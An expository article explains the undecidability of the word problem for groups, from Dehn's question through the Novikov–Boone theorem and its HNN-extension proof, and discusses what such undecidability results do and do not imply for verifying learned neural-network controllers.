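# The undecidable word problem for groups and the verification of learned controllers

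## The two questions: equal words in a group, and a controller that meets its specification

In algebra, the word problem for groups is to find a method that settles, in every case, whether two strings of symbols stand for the same element of a group. Max Dehn posed it in 1911. In the 1950s, Pyotr Novikov and William Boone independently proved that no such method exists for some groups.

The engineering question is whether a learned controller meets its specification. A controller maps observations to actions. In a car, for example, it may read the distance to an obstacle and set the brakes. A learned controller gets its parameters from training, as when engineers fit a neural network by trial and reward instead of writing the rules by hand. Verifying it means proving that it does what a precise specification demands. As with the word problem, one would like a single method for all cases,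 but the theorem of Novikov and Boone gives reason to suspect that none exists.

### Groups, relators and words

A group is a set with an associative product, an identity element that changes nothing, and for each element an inverse that undoes it. The rotations that carry an equilateral triangle onto itself form a group of three elements. The integers form an infinite group with addition as the product.

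Nobody can write out the full multiplication table of an infinite group, so mathematicians often describe one by a presentation, which consists of generators and relators. Every element of the group is a product of generators and their inverses. A word is a finite string of these, and a relator is a word that the presentation sets equal to the identity. Conrad, in *Why Word Problems Are Hard*, builds the group from the free group, where a word can be shortened only by cancelling a letter with an adjacent inverse. The construction then sets equal to the identity every relator r, every conjugate trt⁻¹ of a relator by a word t, all products and inverses of these, and nothing else.

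The group ⟨a | aaa⟩ has one generator, a, and one relator, aaa. Deleting aaa from the word aaaaa leaves aa. Failing to shorten aa further doesn't prove that it differs from the identity, since another sequence of steps might reduce it. We can prove that it differs by interpreting a as a 120-degree rotation of an equilateral triangle. Three rotations return the triangle to its original position, so the relator holds, but two do not. Therefore aa is not the identity, and neither is aaaaa.

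The presentation ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩ uses an equation where the first used a relator, but the difference is only notation, since ab = ba is equivalent to the relator aba⁻¹b⁻¹. Because the letters can move past one another, the word abba⁻¹b⁻¹b⁻¹ equals aa⁻¹bbb⁻¹b⁻¹, which cancels to the identity. In this group, a word is the identity exactly when each letter occurs as often as its inverse, so counting letters is enough to decide.

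Counting is not enough in general. Conrad gives the example ⟨x, y | xy = y²x, xy = yx²⟩. The two equations give y²x = yx². Cancelling y on the left gives yx = x², and cancelling x on the right gives y = x. The equation xy = yx² then becomes x² = x³, so x is the identity, and so is y. The group therefore has only one element and all words in it are equal, which is not obvious from the presentation.

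Two words g and h are equal in a group exactly when gh⁻¹ is the identity, so it is enough to ask which words equal the identity. Dehn posed the problem in this form and asked for a method that decides it in finitely many steps. According to MacTutor's *Word problems for groups*, he came to it from topology, through the study of knots, and remarked that solving it for all groups might be "as impossible as solving all mathematical problems". Müller-Stach (2017), in *Max Dehn, Axel Thue, and the Undecidable*, doubts that Dehn meant "impossible" in the later, technical sense, since a mathematical theory of algorithms emerged only around 1936. Novikov in 1955 and Boone in 1958 published proofs that there is a group with finitely many generators and relators for which no algorithm decides whether a word equals the identity.

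### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, each of which can be written as a finite string. The problem is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer to every question in the family, and undecidable otherwise. Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" when a set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, distinguishes the two senses, and only the first matters here.

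The model case is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose some procedure always decided this correctly. Then we could use it to write a program q that takes any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p stops, q loops forever, and if p does not stop, q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

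Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) find neither the halting problem nor this argument in that paper. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because his paper supplied the framework and proved that an equivalent problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable.

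The halting problem is undecidable, but we can confirm that a program halts by running it. If it halts, we find out after finitely many steps, and if it doesn't, the run never ends. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" answer in finitely many steps but may run forever when the answer is "no".

The word problem of every finitely presented group is semi-decidable too. After cancellation, the words that equal the identity are exactly the products of conjugates of relators and their inverses. A computer can list these products and compare each with the given word. This search eventually finds the word if it equals the identity, and otherwise runs forever. A second procedure that listed the words *different* from the identity would make the problem decidable, because one could run both until either found the word. The turning triangle provides such a procedure for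 ⟨a | aaa⟩, but none can exist for the groups of Novikov and Boone.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. An algorithm for B could then solve A by running on the translated instances, so if A is undecidable, B is as well. Poonen describes the theorem of Novikov and Boone as a reduction from the halting problem. There is a finitely presented group in which any program p can be translated into a word w that equals the identity exactly when p halts.

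To show that controllers are hard to check, one has to translate the word problem, or another undecidable problem, into questions about controllers. A translation in the other direction, from questions about controllers into word problems, does not show this.

### One group or all groups

The word problem has two versions. In the first, the presentation is fixed and only the word varies. In the second, called the uniform word problem, the algorithm also takes the presentation as input and must work for every group in some class.

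Novikov and Boone settled the first question with a group whose word problem is undecidable. This also settles the second, because a uniform algorithm would work for their group. But the lack of a uniform algorithm does not imply that any single group has an undecidable word problem. *On the word problem for just infinite groups* (Talambutsa, 2025) gives an example using presentations with infinitely many generators a₁, a₂, a₃, … and relations that a program lists one by one. For a given machine M, the program runs M on its own description and lists the relation aₖ₊₁ = 1 after each step k at which M is still running. If M stops at step d, the program lists a₁ = 1, skips aₔ₊₁, and continues with aₔ₊₂ = 1 and all the later ones. Either way exactly one generator survives, so the group is a copy of the integers. Its word problem is easy once we know which generator survived, but a₁ = 1 holds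 exactly when M stops, so no algorithm can solve the word problem for all these presentations.

Müller-Stach reports a theorem of Boone and Rogers that no single algorithm solves the word problem for all the finitely presented groups in which it is solvable. Each of these groups has an algorithm, but no general procedure finds and applies the right one for all of them.

The halting problem has the same two versions. Davis posed it for one fixed machine with varying starting conditions, while the usual modern version takes the machine as an input. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the two are equally hard if the fixed machine is universal, meaning it can run any program given to it. Verifying controllers with a general tool is a uniform problem, because the controller is part of the input.

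### The controller and its environment

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains its method, which relies on the theorem prover KeYmaera X, with a deliberately crude model of a car. The car's position on a line is p, which can be read as its distance from a wall, and the car is safe as long as p > 0. At least once every T seconds, the controller reads p and sets the velocity v, which changes immediately. A negative velocity moves the car toward the wall, so the car stays safe until the next decision if p + Tv > 0. With p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, a velocity of −18 metres per second leaves at least one metre to spare, while −22 may put the car into the wall.

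The wall, the road and the motion of the car make up the environment. The controller and the environment form a closed loop. The position determines the velocity, the velocity changes the position, and the new position goes back to the controller. A proof about the network alone, which engineers call open-loop verification, covers a single pass from input to output.

Real cars have momentum, which makes the loop essential. Suppose that the controller sets the brakes instead of the velocity and that the car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. At a distance of 30 metres, p is still well above zero, but no action can prevent the crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a car like this to explain why it does not help to block only the last action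 before a violation, since the action that made the violation unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give the set-up a general mathematical form. Time advances in steps of length δ. If x is the present state, the possible next states are

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where u is the neural network, F describes how the environment moves by itself, the matrix B describes how actions enter the motion, and ε ranges over the disturbances one wishes to allow. The specification names a set of starting states, a number of steps, a set of unsafe states and a goal set. Every run must reach the goal at some step, and no run may touch an unsafe state at any step. For the braking car the unsafe states are those with p ≤ 0, and the goal might be to stand still between one and three metres from the wall.

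A specification can also be a temporal formula, which constrains the order and timing of events. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example that whenever a quantity reaches a critical threshold, it must fall back below it in the near future. For the car, a formula could require that whenever the distance drops below ten metres, the speed must drop below two metres per second within three seconds. Controllers are easier to specify than many other networks, because a requirement such as "do not hit the wall" is easy to write down. By contrast, Bollig remarks that if anyone could write down mathematically when a picture shows a dog, there would probably be no need for a network to recognise dogs.

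Finally, the specification may itself be a controller that people already understand and trust. The task is then equivalence checking, which means deciding whether the learned controller and the reference behave alike on every allowed input. A small network from Bollig's notes shows why a few tests cannot answer this. With one choice of weights, it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. With less tidy weights, like those that training produces, it approximates the maximum fairly well on three pairs of inputs, returning 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but it returns 107.9 for 100 and 0.

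Safety often doesn't require exact agreement. Prebet and colleagues use a looser reference called a control envelope, which permits a range of actions in each state. The crude car's envelope permits every velocity with p + Tv > 0, and a network conforms to it if its output satisfies that inequality at every p > 0.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a controller, a description of the environment and a specification, and tries to prove that the specification holds. It is sound if it never certifies a system that violates its specification. It is complete for a class of systems if it settles every instance in that class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound.

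Useful verifiers often give up completeness for speed. They replace the exact set of states that the system can reach with a larger set that includes it and is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may be unsafe, or it may never reach that state. A failure to certify a controller therefore does not show that it is unsafe, as Kresse and colleagues stress.

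Suppose that the crude car is between 10 and 12 metres from the wall, again with T = 0.5, and that the network never sets a velocity below −19 there. The car is safe, since it stays at least half a metre from the wall. But a quick estimate may only establish that the velocity is no lower than −22, which would let the car travel 11 metres, so the verifier has to return "unknown". It can then cut the interval in two and estimate each half separately, which usually gives tighter bounds. Akinwande and colleagues describe how verifiers for networks in isolation recover completeness by such splitting, called branch-and-bound. Such a verifier divides the problem until it has certified every piece or found a counterexample.

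A verifier's soundness also holds only for the mathematical model it analyses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) misleads every sound verifier known to the research team by exploiting differences between a network at full precision and the same network as deployed.

A sound and complete verifier that always stops would be an algorithm for deciding whether a controller meets its specification. The theorem of Novikov and Boone, or the way they proved it, would show that no such verifier can exist if one could compute, from each word in one of their groups, a controller and a specification such that the controller meets the specification exactly when the word equals the identity. Whether this is possible may well depend on the controller, for instance on whether it has a memory and how long it runs in its loop. The question is which learned controllers allow such a translation, and what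 one can still prove about the others.

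## How finitely many relations can encode a computation

Novikov and Boone needed a fixed, finite list of relations that could imitate a computer running any program for any length of time. Such a list can exist because computing steps and relations both act locally. A step changes only a few symbols in the computer's memory, and using a relation replaces only a short piece of a word.

### A Turing machine written as a monoid

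Proofs of this kind use a simple model of a computer, the Turing machine. Bors (2014), in *On the Word Problem for Groups*, describes it as a device that works on an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head stands over one cell, and the machine is in one of finitely many states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine, according to a finite table, which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it reaches its halting state.

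A machine can test whether a row of a's has even length by switching between two states, p and q. It starts over the leftmost a in state p. At each a, it switches state and moves one cell to the right. Once past the last a, it halts if it is in state p and stays there forever if it is in state q.

A single string can record the whole situation if it has a mark # at each end of the row and the letter for the state just before the symbol under the head. For a row of two a's, the starting string is #paa#. The relations pa = aq, qa = ap and p# = h# describe the machine, where h is the halting state. A machine that reaches the end of the row in state q stays there, so the string doesn't change and no relation is needed. Two more relations, ah = h and ha = h, remove the a's once the machine has halted, so every halting run ends in the same word #h#.

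These five relations define a monoid, which is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses (older papers use the term semigroup). For two a's, the derivation is #paa# = #aqa# = #aap# = #aah# = #ah# = #h#. The first three equalities are steps of the machine, and the last two clear the tape. For one a, #pa# equals only #aq#, because the one relation that applies to #aq# is pa = aq, which leads back to #pa#. So #pa# does not equal #h#, which matches the fact that the machine never halts on a single a.

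The machine runs only forward, but equations work in both directions and so also allow the step back from #aq# to #pa#. A chain of equations might therefore reach #h# by a detour that no run of the machine follows. Lazarus (2020), in *Undecidability in Topology*, rules this out as follows. Suppose a chain leads from a starting word to a word containing h, and consider the part up to the first h. Its last step is forward, because only the halting relation p# = h# can introduce an h. If the chain steps back from a word to a predecessor and then forward again, it returns to the word it just left, since the machine's table allows only one next step, so one can delete both steps. After all such deletions no backward step remains, and the remaining chain is an ordinary run of the machine.

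The same translation works for every Turing machine. A move to the left takes one relation for each symbol that may stand to the left of the head, and when the head reaches a mark #, a further relation inserts a blank cell. Since the machine's table is finite, so is the number of relations. Translating a universal machine produces a single monoid, with finitely many generators and relations, in which no algorithm decides whether a given word equals #h#. This requires an unlimited tape. If the tape had a fixed length, there would be only finitely many strings, and one could settle every question by listing them, as with #pa#.

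Andrei Markov and Emil Post proved this theorem independently in 1947. The Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue had posed the word problem for monoids in 1914, in a local journal that few people read, and Post learned of the paper from the logician Alonzo Church. Müller-Stach adds that Church himself had announced an undecidable example in 1937, but with what seemed to be an infinite set of relations.

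### Why inverses spoil the encoding

Reading the same five relations as relations of a group does not give a group with an undecidable word problem, because every letter in a group has an inverse. Cancelling # from both sides of p# = h# leaves p = h, so the machine could halt anywhere, not only at the end of the row. The word #pa# would then equal #ha#, and hence #h#, although the machine runs forever on a single a. Cancelling h from both sides of a h = h also makes a equal to the identity, which erases the tape.

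Alan Turing tried to get around this. The obituary *William Werner Boone* (1985) cites Turing's colleague Bernhard Neumann, who said that the two of them announced contradictory solutions of the word problem for groups in the same week in Manchester, and that both had to withdraw. Turing saved part of his result, and in 1950 he published a finitely presented monoid that allows cancellation and still has an undecidable word problem. Müller-Stach explains that this did not settle the question for groups, because the monoids in these proofs do not embed in groups. But Novikov used Turing's method in his 1955 proof, and the obituary credits Turing's paper with the crucial idea for the last step of Boone's proof.

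### HNN extensions and Britton's lemma

Encoding a machine in a group requires a way to add relations and know exactly which new equalities they create. Graham Higman, Bernhard Neumann and Hanna Neumann provided one in 1949, called the HNN extension after their initials.

An HNN extension starts with a group G, two subgroups A and B, and a one-to-one matching φ of their elements that respects products (an isomorphism). The construction adds one new generator t, called the stable letter, and the relation t⁻¹at = φ(a) for every element a of A. If finitely many elements generate A, one relation for each of them is enough. *HNN extensions and embedding theorems for groups* (Bridson and Nyberg-Brodda, 2025) recounts the main theorem, whose original proof takes less than a page. The theorem is that G is a subgroup of the larger group, so two words in the old generators are equal after the extension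 only if they were equal before it.

Because A and B are isomorphic, the added relations do not force any nontrivial element of the original group to equal the identity. Without an isomorphism, they could. For example, suppose a has order 3, b has order 2, and we add the relation t⁻¹at = b. Then b³ = t⁻¹a³t = 1, and since b² = 1 as well, both b and a must equal the identity.

The theorem covers words without t. John Britton proved a lemma for words that contain t. If such a word equals the identity, it must contain a piece t⁻¹at with a in A, or a piece tbt⁻¹ with b in B. One can replace this piece with φ(a) or φ⁻¹(b), which removes one t and one t⁻¹, and then search the new word for another such piece. If a word still contains t but has no such piece, it is not the identity.

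For example, suppose G consists of the powers of a single letter x, A contains all of them, B contains only the even ones, and φ doubles the exponent. The relation is then t⁻¹xt = x². The word tx⁶t⁻¹ equals x³, because x⁶ lies in B. But x³ lies outside B, so by Britton's lemma tx³t⁻¹ does not equal any power of x. The letters t and t⁻¹ can disappear only around an element of A (for t⁻¹…t) or B (for t…t⁻¹). If these subgroups consist of codes for the configurations to which a machine's rule applies, then t and t⁻¹ disappear only where the machine could make a step.

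### The halting problem inside a group

Lazarus carries this out in full, following a proof in Stillwell's *The word problem and the isomorphism problem for groups* (1982). The proof replaces strings with pairs of numbers (u, v). Each symbol and state of the machine gets its own digit, say 0 for a blank cell, 1 for a, 2 for p and 3 for q. Then u consists of the digits to the left of the head followed by the state, and v consists of the digits from the head onward, read from right to left, so that the symbol under the head is the last digit of v. If the machine starts in state p with two a's, the pair is (2, 11). After one step the machine is in state q with one a behind it and one under the head, which gives (13, 1), and the next step gives (112, 0).

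In this form each step is simple arithmetic on the last digits. When the machine is in state p over an a and another a follows, the step is

(10U + 2, 100V + 11) → (100U + 13, 10V + 1),

where U and V stand for the rest of the tape on either side and may be any numbers at all. With U = V = 0 this is the step from (2, 11) to (13, 1).

The group begins with three generators x, y and z and the single relation xy = yx. The word

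W(u, v) = x⁻ᵘy⁻ᵛ z xᵘyᵛ

is the code for the pair (u, v). Lazarus proves that the codes of different pairs are independent, in the sense that no product of them and their inverses is the identity except by cancelling a code against its own inverse.

For the step above, one adds a stable letter t₁ and three relations:

- t₁⁻¹x¹⁰t₁ = x¹⁰⁰
- t₁⁻¹y¹⁰⁰t₁ = y¹⁰
- t₁⁻¹W(2, 11)t₁ = W(13, 1)

These three relations cover the step for every content of the rest of the tape. Since x and y commute, the code of (10U + 2, 100V + 11) is W(2, 11) conjugated by x to the power 10U and y to the power 100V. Conjugation by t₁ turns these powers into x to the power 100U and y to the power 10V, and it turns W(2, 11) into W(13, 1). The result is the code of (100U + 13, 10V + 1), the pair that the rule produces. Lazarus checks that the relations come from an isomorphism between two subgroups, so the extension is an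 HNN extension and Britton's lemma applies. Therefore t₁⁻¹W(u, v)t₁ is the code of another pair only if the rule takes (u, v) to that pair. For example, t₁⁻¹W(3, 11)t₁ is not the code of another pair, because W(3, 11) describes a machine in state q, where the rule does not apply.

Each rule of the machine gets its own stable letters in the same way, one for every symbol that can stand beside the cells concerned. Let t₂ be the letter for the step from (13, 1) to (112, 0). Then W(2, 11) = t₁W(13, 1)t₁⁻¹ and W(13, 1) = t₂W(112, 0)t₂⁻¹, and together

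W(2, 11) = t₁t₂ W(112, 0) t₂⁻¹t₁⁻¹.

The letters around W(112, 0) list the steps of the run in order.

We can make the machine clear its tape before halting, so that it always halts in the same configuration. Call the code of this configuration W₀, and let H be the subgroup generated by W₀ and all the stable letters. If the machine halts when started from (u, v), then W(u, v) is a product like the one above and lies in H. The proof of the converse uses Britton's lemma. Suppose W(u, v) lies in H, so that it equals a product of stable letters and copies of W₀. Since W(u, v) contains no stable letters, those in the product must all cancel, and a pair can cancel only around a code to which the corresponding rule applies, forward or backward. This leaves a product of codes of configurations that are connected to the halting configuration by forward and backward steps. Because the codes are independent,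 this product can equal W(u, v) only if (u, v) is one of those configurations. Since the machine has only one possible next step in each configuration, the argument about detours shows that it gets from (u, v) to the halting configuration by forward steps alone.

The question whether the machine halts is now a question about membership in H. A last HNN extension turns it into a question about the identity. It adds a letter k that commutes with W₀ and with each stable letter, and therefore with every element of H. By Britton's lemma k commutes with no other element of the group. For the code W of any starting configuration,

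W k W⁻¹ k⁻¹ = 1

holds exactly when the machine halts. If the machine is universal, no algorithm can decide which of these words equal the identity, and the theorem of Novikov and Boone follows.

### From 143 pages to a computer-checked proof

The original proofs were much harder to read. Novikov's took 143 pages. Boone developed his in six papers between 1954 and 1957, announced the theorem in 1958 and published a full account in 1959. Bridson and Nyberg-Brodda remark that both authors immediately introduce notation made for this one theorem and give no conceptual reason why it is true. They also mention that the group in Novikov's first announcement, in 1952, may have had a decidable word problem. In 1957 Higman pointed out to Boone that HNN extensions would simplify several of his arguments. Britton then used them systematically, and Bridson and Nyberg-Brodda consider his 1963 proof the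 first approachable one. He starts from the undecidable monoid of Markov and Post and builds the group from it by a sequence of HNN extensions. According to Lazarus, proofs in this style take about ten pages.

A computer has since checked the theorem. Morrison set it as a problem in *Novikov's theorem* for lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard theorems for provers that work in Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The problem is to prove that, for some number n, there is a finite set of relators in n letters for which no computable procedure decides whether a word is the identity. Lean's mathematical library already contained HNN extensions, Britton's lemma and a theory of computable functions, but no translation of Turing machines into finitely presented groups. The problem was still unsolved in June 2026, but lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*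 now lists it among the 264 problems that Axiom Prover, a system by Axiom Math, has solved.

### Certificates for equality

Equality is semi-decidable because two equal words have a certificate of their equality, a finite derivation that anyone can check line by line. In the group above, the certificate for a halting run contains the run, written in stable letters, so a long computation has a long certificate.

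In a group with an undecidable word problem, no computable function of word length bounds the length of the shortest certificate for every word that equals the identity. If such a function existed, one could decide the word problem by computing the bound for a given word and checking every candidate certificate up to that length. The word would equal the identity exactly when one of the candidates proved it.

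Many particular inequalities have certificates, although inequality in general does not. The complete list of words equal to #pa# certifies that #pa# differs from #h#, and Britton's lemma certifies that tx³t⁻¹ is not a power of x. Lazarus notes, however, that proof can be impossible even for a single word. For instance, suppose the machine searches for a contradiction in a fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. If the system is consistent, the search never ends and the corresponding word is not the identity. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof of this exists within the system.

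### Small presentations

Encoding a universal machine with many rules produces a large presentation, but some groups with an undecidable word problem are simple enough to write out in full. Collins (1986) gives one in *A Simple Presentation of a Group with Unsolvable Word Problem*. Collins reports that topologists worried about the groups they were studying had reassured themselves that undecidability occurs only in groups too complicated to write down, and wrote out the presentation to counter that belief.

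Markov had needed 33 relations to give a monoid an undecidable word problem, but in 1957 G. S. Ceitin found one with only seven. Its generators are a, b, c, d and e. Four of the relations make a and b each commute with c and d, and the other three are ce = eca, de = edb and cca = ccae.

Collins uses a variant by Ceitin that keeps six of these relations and replaces cca = ccae by cdca = cdcae, caaa = aaa and daaa = aaa. In this monoid no algorithm decides which words equal aaa. A method by V. V. Borisov turns it into a group with the additional generators p, q, r, t and k, where p and q no longer have anything to do with states. The group has 27 relations:

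- p¹⁰s = sp, qs = sq¹⁰ and rs = sr, for each s among a, b, c, d and e;
- pⁿLqⁿr = rpⁿRqⁿ, where L = R is relation number n of the monoid, for n from 1 to 9;
- pt = tp and qt = tq;
- k commutes with a⁻³ta³.

The powers of p and q identify the monoid's relations by number, and moving r across a block marked with these powers replaces one side of a relation with the other. Relation 1, ac = ca, becomes pacqr = rpcaq in the group. The last relation has the same role as the letter k in the proof above. Borisov showed that, for every word w in the letters a to e, k commutes with w⁻¹tw exactly when w equals aaa in the monoid. The 27 relations contain 421 letters and fit on half a page.

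Fewer relations are enough if their length doesn't matter. Yuri Matiyasevich found a monoid with an undecidable word problem and only three relations, one of them several hundred letters long. Borisov's construction turns this monoid into a group with 14 relators, and another of his tricks reduces the number to 12. Lazarus still cited Borisov's 12 in 2020. Wilhelm Magnus proved in 1932 that every group with a single relator has a decidable word problem.

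The range between is mostly unexplored. Collins found it hard to believe that two relators could encode an undecidable problem, but conceded that there was hardly any theory of two-relator groups. This had not changed by the end of 2025. Bridson and Nyberg-Brodda ask how many relators a finitely presented group needs to contain a copy of every finitely presented group. They know an example with 21 relators and can exclude only one, by Magnus's theorem. They could also exclude two if anybody had proved that every two-relator group has a decidable word problem.

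### Higman's embedding theorem

In the proof above, three relations replaced an infinite family that had one relation for each possible content of the tape. Higman proved in 1961 that this kind of compression is possible for every recursively presented group, meaning a group with finitely many generators and a possibly infinite list of relators that a program can print one after another. His embedding theorem states that a finitely generated group is a subgroup of some finitely presented group if and only if it is recursively presented.

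One direction is easy because, given a finitely presented group and finitely many of its elements, a program can list all consequences of the relators and print those that involve only the chosen elements. The other direction is deep, and Higman's proof is long and technical and uses many HNN extensions.

The theorem gives a quick second proof of the undecidability of the word problem. Choose a set E of natural numbers that a program can list but no program can decide, such as the numbers of the programs that halt. Take four generators a, b, c and d, and for every m in E the relation

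b⁻ᵐabᵐ = d⁻ᵐcdᵐ.

In this group the equation holds for a number m exactly when m belongs to E, so the word problem is undecidable. The group has infinitely many relations, but by Higman's theorem it lies inside a finitely presented group. An algorithm that solved the word problem in the larger group would also solve it in the smaller one, so the larger group's word problem is undecidable too. Bridson and Nyberg-Brodda consider this the model of a conceptual proof, since strange groups are easy to build with infinitely many relations but hard to build with finitely many.

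In a later refinement, Birget, Ol'shanskii, Rips and Sapir proved in 2002 that the word problem of a finitely generated group is in the class NP if and only if the group embeds in a finitely presented group with a polynomial isoperimetric function. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that one can check in time polynomial in the length of the question. The isoperimetric function measures how many uses of the relators it takes to reduce a word to the identity. So if short certificates of any kind exist, one can choose the larger group so that derivations from its relators are also short certificates.

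### The Adian–Rabin theorem

The word problem asks about words in a given group. Other questions ask about the group that a presentation defines, such as whether it is finite, whether it is abelian (all its elements commute), or whether it has more than one element. Sergei Adian and Michael Rabin proved in the 1950s that no algorithm answers such questions for all finite presentations. Their theorem covers every Markov property. A property is Markov if at least one finitely presented group has it and some other finitely presented group is not a subgroup of any group that has it. Being abelian is a Markov property because the integers are abelian and a non-abelian group cannot be a subgroup of an abelian one.

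Lazarus gives a short proof for one such property, that of being free, which means having a presentation with no relators. Let L be the undecidable group from the proof above, with the letter k included. Given a word w in the generators of L, add to the presentation a new letter kₛ and the relation kₛ⁻¹wkₛ = s for each generator s. If w is the identity, these relations make every s trivial, which leaves only the new letters with no relations between them, so the new group is free. If w is not the identity, then w and all the generators of L have infinite order, so each new relation matches two infinite cyclic subgroups and defines an HNN extension. The new group then contains L, so its word problem is also undecidable, and it cannot be free because cancellation solves the word problem in a free group. An algorithm that recognised free groups from their presentations would therefore decide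 which words w are the identity in L, which is impossible.

Adian's original proof fills almost 60 pages and Rabin's between 10 and 15, while textbook proofs that use HNN extensions and Britton's lemma take less than two. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every finite presentation, but the answer for a particular presentation may be obvious. For example, ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩ is clearly abelian, and ⟨a | aaa⟩ is clearly finite.

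## What an undecidability theorem does and does not say about a given AI system

One might argue from groups to controllers as follows:

1. No algorithm decides equality for all finitely presented groups or monoids.
2. A controller and its specification also have finite descriptions.
3. Therefore no algorithm decides, for every controller and every specification, whether the two match.

Both premises are true. A neural network is a finite list of numbers with a finite diagram of connections, and a specification is a finite formula or a second controller. But the conclusion doesn't follow, as Boolean circuits show. A Boolean circuit is a finite diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into output bits. Suppose one circuit computes "x and (y or z)" and another computes "(x and y) or (x and z)". Trying all eight combinations of the three inputs shows that the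 circuits always agree. For n input bits there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the check soon becomes very slow as n grows, but equality of circuits is decidable because the check always ends with the right answer.

Circuits have finite descriptions, just as neural networks do. If having a finite description were enough to make equality undecidable, equality of circuits would be undecidable, which is false. Almost everything a computer handles has a finite description, including the words of ⟨a, b | ab = ba⟩, a group whose word problem can be solved by counting letters.

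### The missing reduction

The argument lacks the premise that the word problem reduces to the verification problem for the class of controllers in question. Such a reduction would have to translate words into controllers.

The direction of the translation is easy to get wrong, because circuits can also be translated into words. In the group built above from a universal Turing machine, the letter k is not the identity. Given two circuits, we can try all inputs and write down the empty word if the circuits agree and the word k if they don't. This is a correct, computable translation of circuit equality into an undecidable word problem, yet circuit equality is decidable. The translation only shows that circuit equality is no harder than the word problem. For the same reason, describing controllers as elements of some group doesn't prove that they are hard to compare, since the elements that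 come up may all be easy to compare.

A reduction in the right direction does exist for some controllers. Suppose a car's controller has unlimited memory and runs forever, and its program contains a word w from a group with an undecidable word problem. At each step the controller keeps the car where it is and writes down the next product of conjugates of relators. If such a product ever cancels to the same word as w, the controller drives the car into a wall. The car is safe exactly when w is not the identity, so no algorithm can decide safety for all controllers of this kind.

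This construction needs unbounded memory and running time, and a circuit has neither, so whether a reduction exists depends on the class of controllers. Less artificial reductions from word problems exist for programs in which certain actions count as equal, and for the products of matrices that describe switched linear systems.

### Families of questions and single questions

Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Any finite family is decidable too, because a program can look up the answers in a table. For example, there are finitely many networks with a given diagram and 32-bit weights, and finitely many specifications of at most a thousand characters. Some finite table therefore lists the right verdict for every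 pair, although nobody could compute or store it.

It therefore makes no sense to call the safety of one particular controller, with one particular specification, undecidable in the sense of Novikov and Boone. Its safety may be very hard to prove, or a given system of axioms may neither prove nor refute it. If a sound system of axioms settled the safety of every controller in an undecidable class, an algorithm could decide safety for the whole class by searching the system's proofs, which contradicts undecidability. So each such system leaves open the safety of some controller in the class, but the theorem doesn't identify that controller, and stronger axioms may settle the case.

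There can be infinitely many questions about even a single system, one for each input. If a fixed controller can run any program it receives as input, as a universal machine can, there may be no algorithm that decides whether it is safe on a given input.

### Which answer has a certificate

Two equal words have a finite derivation that proves them equal, but two different words may have no finite proof that they differ. With controllers it is the other way round. If a controller differs from its reference, the two act differently on some input, and running both on that input confirms it. For example, the small network in Bollig's notes that approximates the larger of two numbers differs from the true maximum on the inputs 100 and 0. Agreement must hold on all inputs, so if there are infinitely many, no list of successful runs proves it. The same goes for safety in a closed loop, where a crash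 happens after finitely many steps and the record of the run proves it.

This assumes that each step takes finite time and that a finite run can violate the specification. No finite run can violate the requirement "the car must stop at some point", because a car that hasn't stopped yet may still stop later.

Because of this reversal, a reduction has to swap the answers, as with the car above, which crashes exactly when w *is* the identity. Suppose instead that a reduction produced a controller that was safe exactly when w was the identity. Whenever w was not the identity, the controller would eventually crash, and the crash would prove it. A derivation proves that w is the identity, so one could decide the word problem by searching for a crash and a derivation at the same time, which is impossible.

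Replacing a question with its negation does not change whether it is decidable, because an algorithm that answers one also answers the other. But it does change what an unbounded search can establish. In a finitely presented group, such a search eventually confirms every true equality. In an undecidable class of controllers, it eventually finds every crash, but for some safe controllers it never finds a proof of safety, whichever sound system of axioms it uses.

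### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

An undecidable problem can still have a useful verifier that is sound, always stops and sometimes returns "unknown". For example, in the group built from a Turing machine, every relator contains the letter t₁ exactly as often as its inverse t₁⁻¹, so a word that contains them in unequal numbers cannot be the identity. A program that counts the two letters and returns "not the identity" if the counts differ and "unknown" otherwise is never wrong, although the word problem of this group is undecidable. The program could also search for an hour for a derivation showing that the word is the identity, and return "identity" if it finds one.

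Such a verifier must answer "unknown" in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would make the verifier complete, which the theorem rules out. One can keep improving the verifier by adding answers to the table, but this will never make it complete. The theorem does not establish whether the unresolved cases include any controller that somebody would want to build.

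### Rice's theorem

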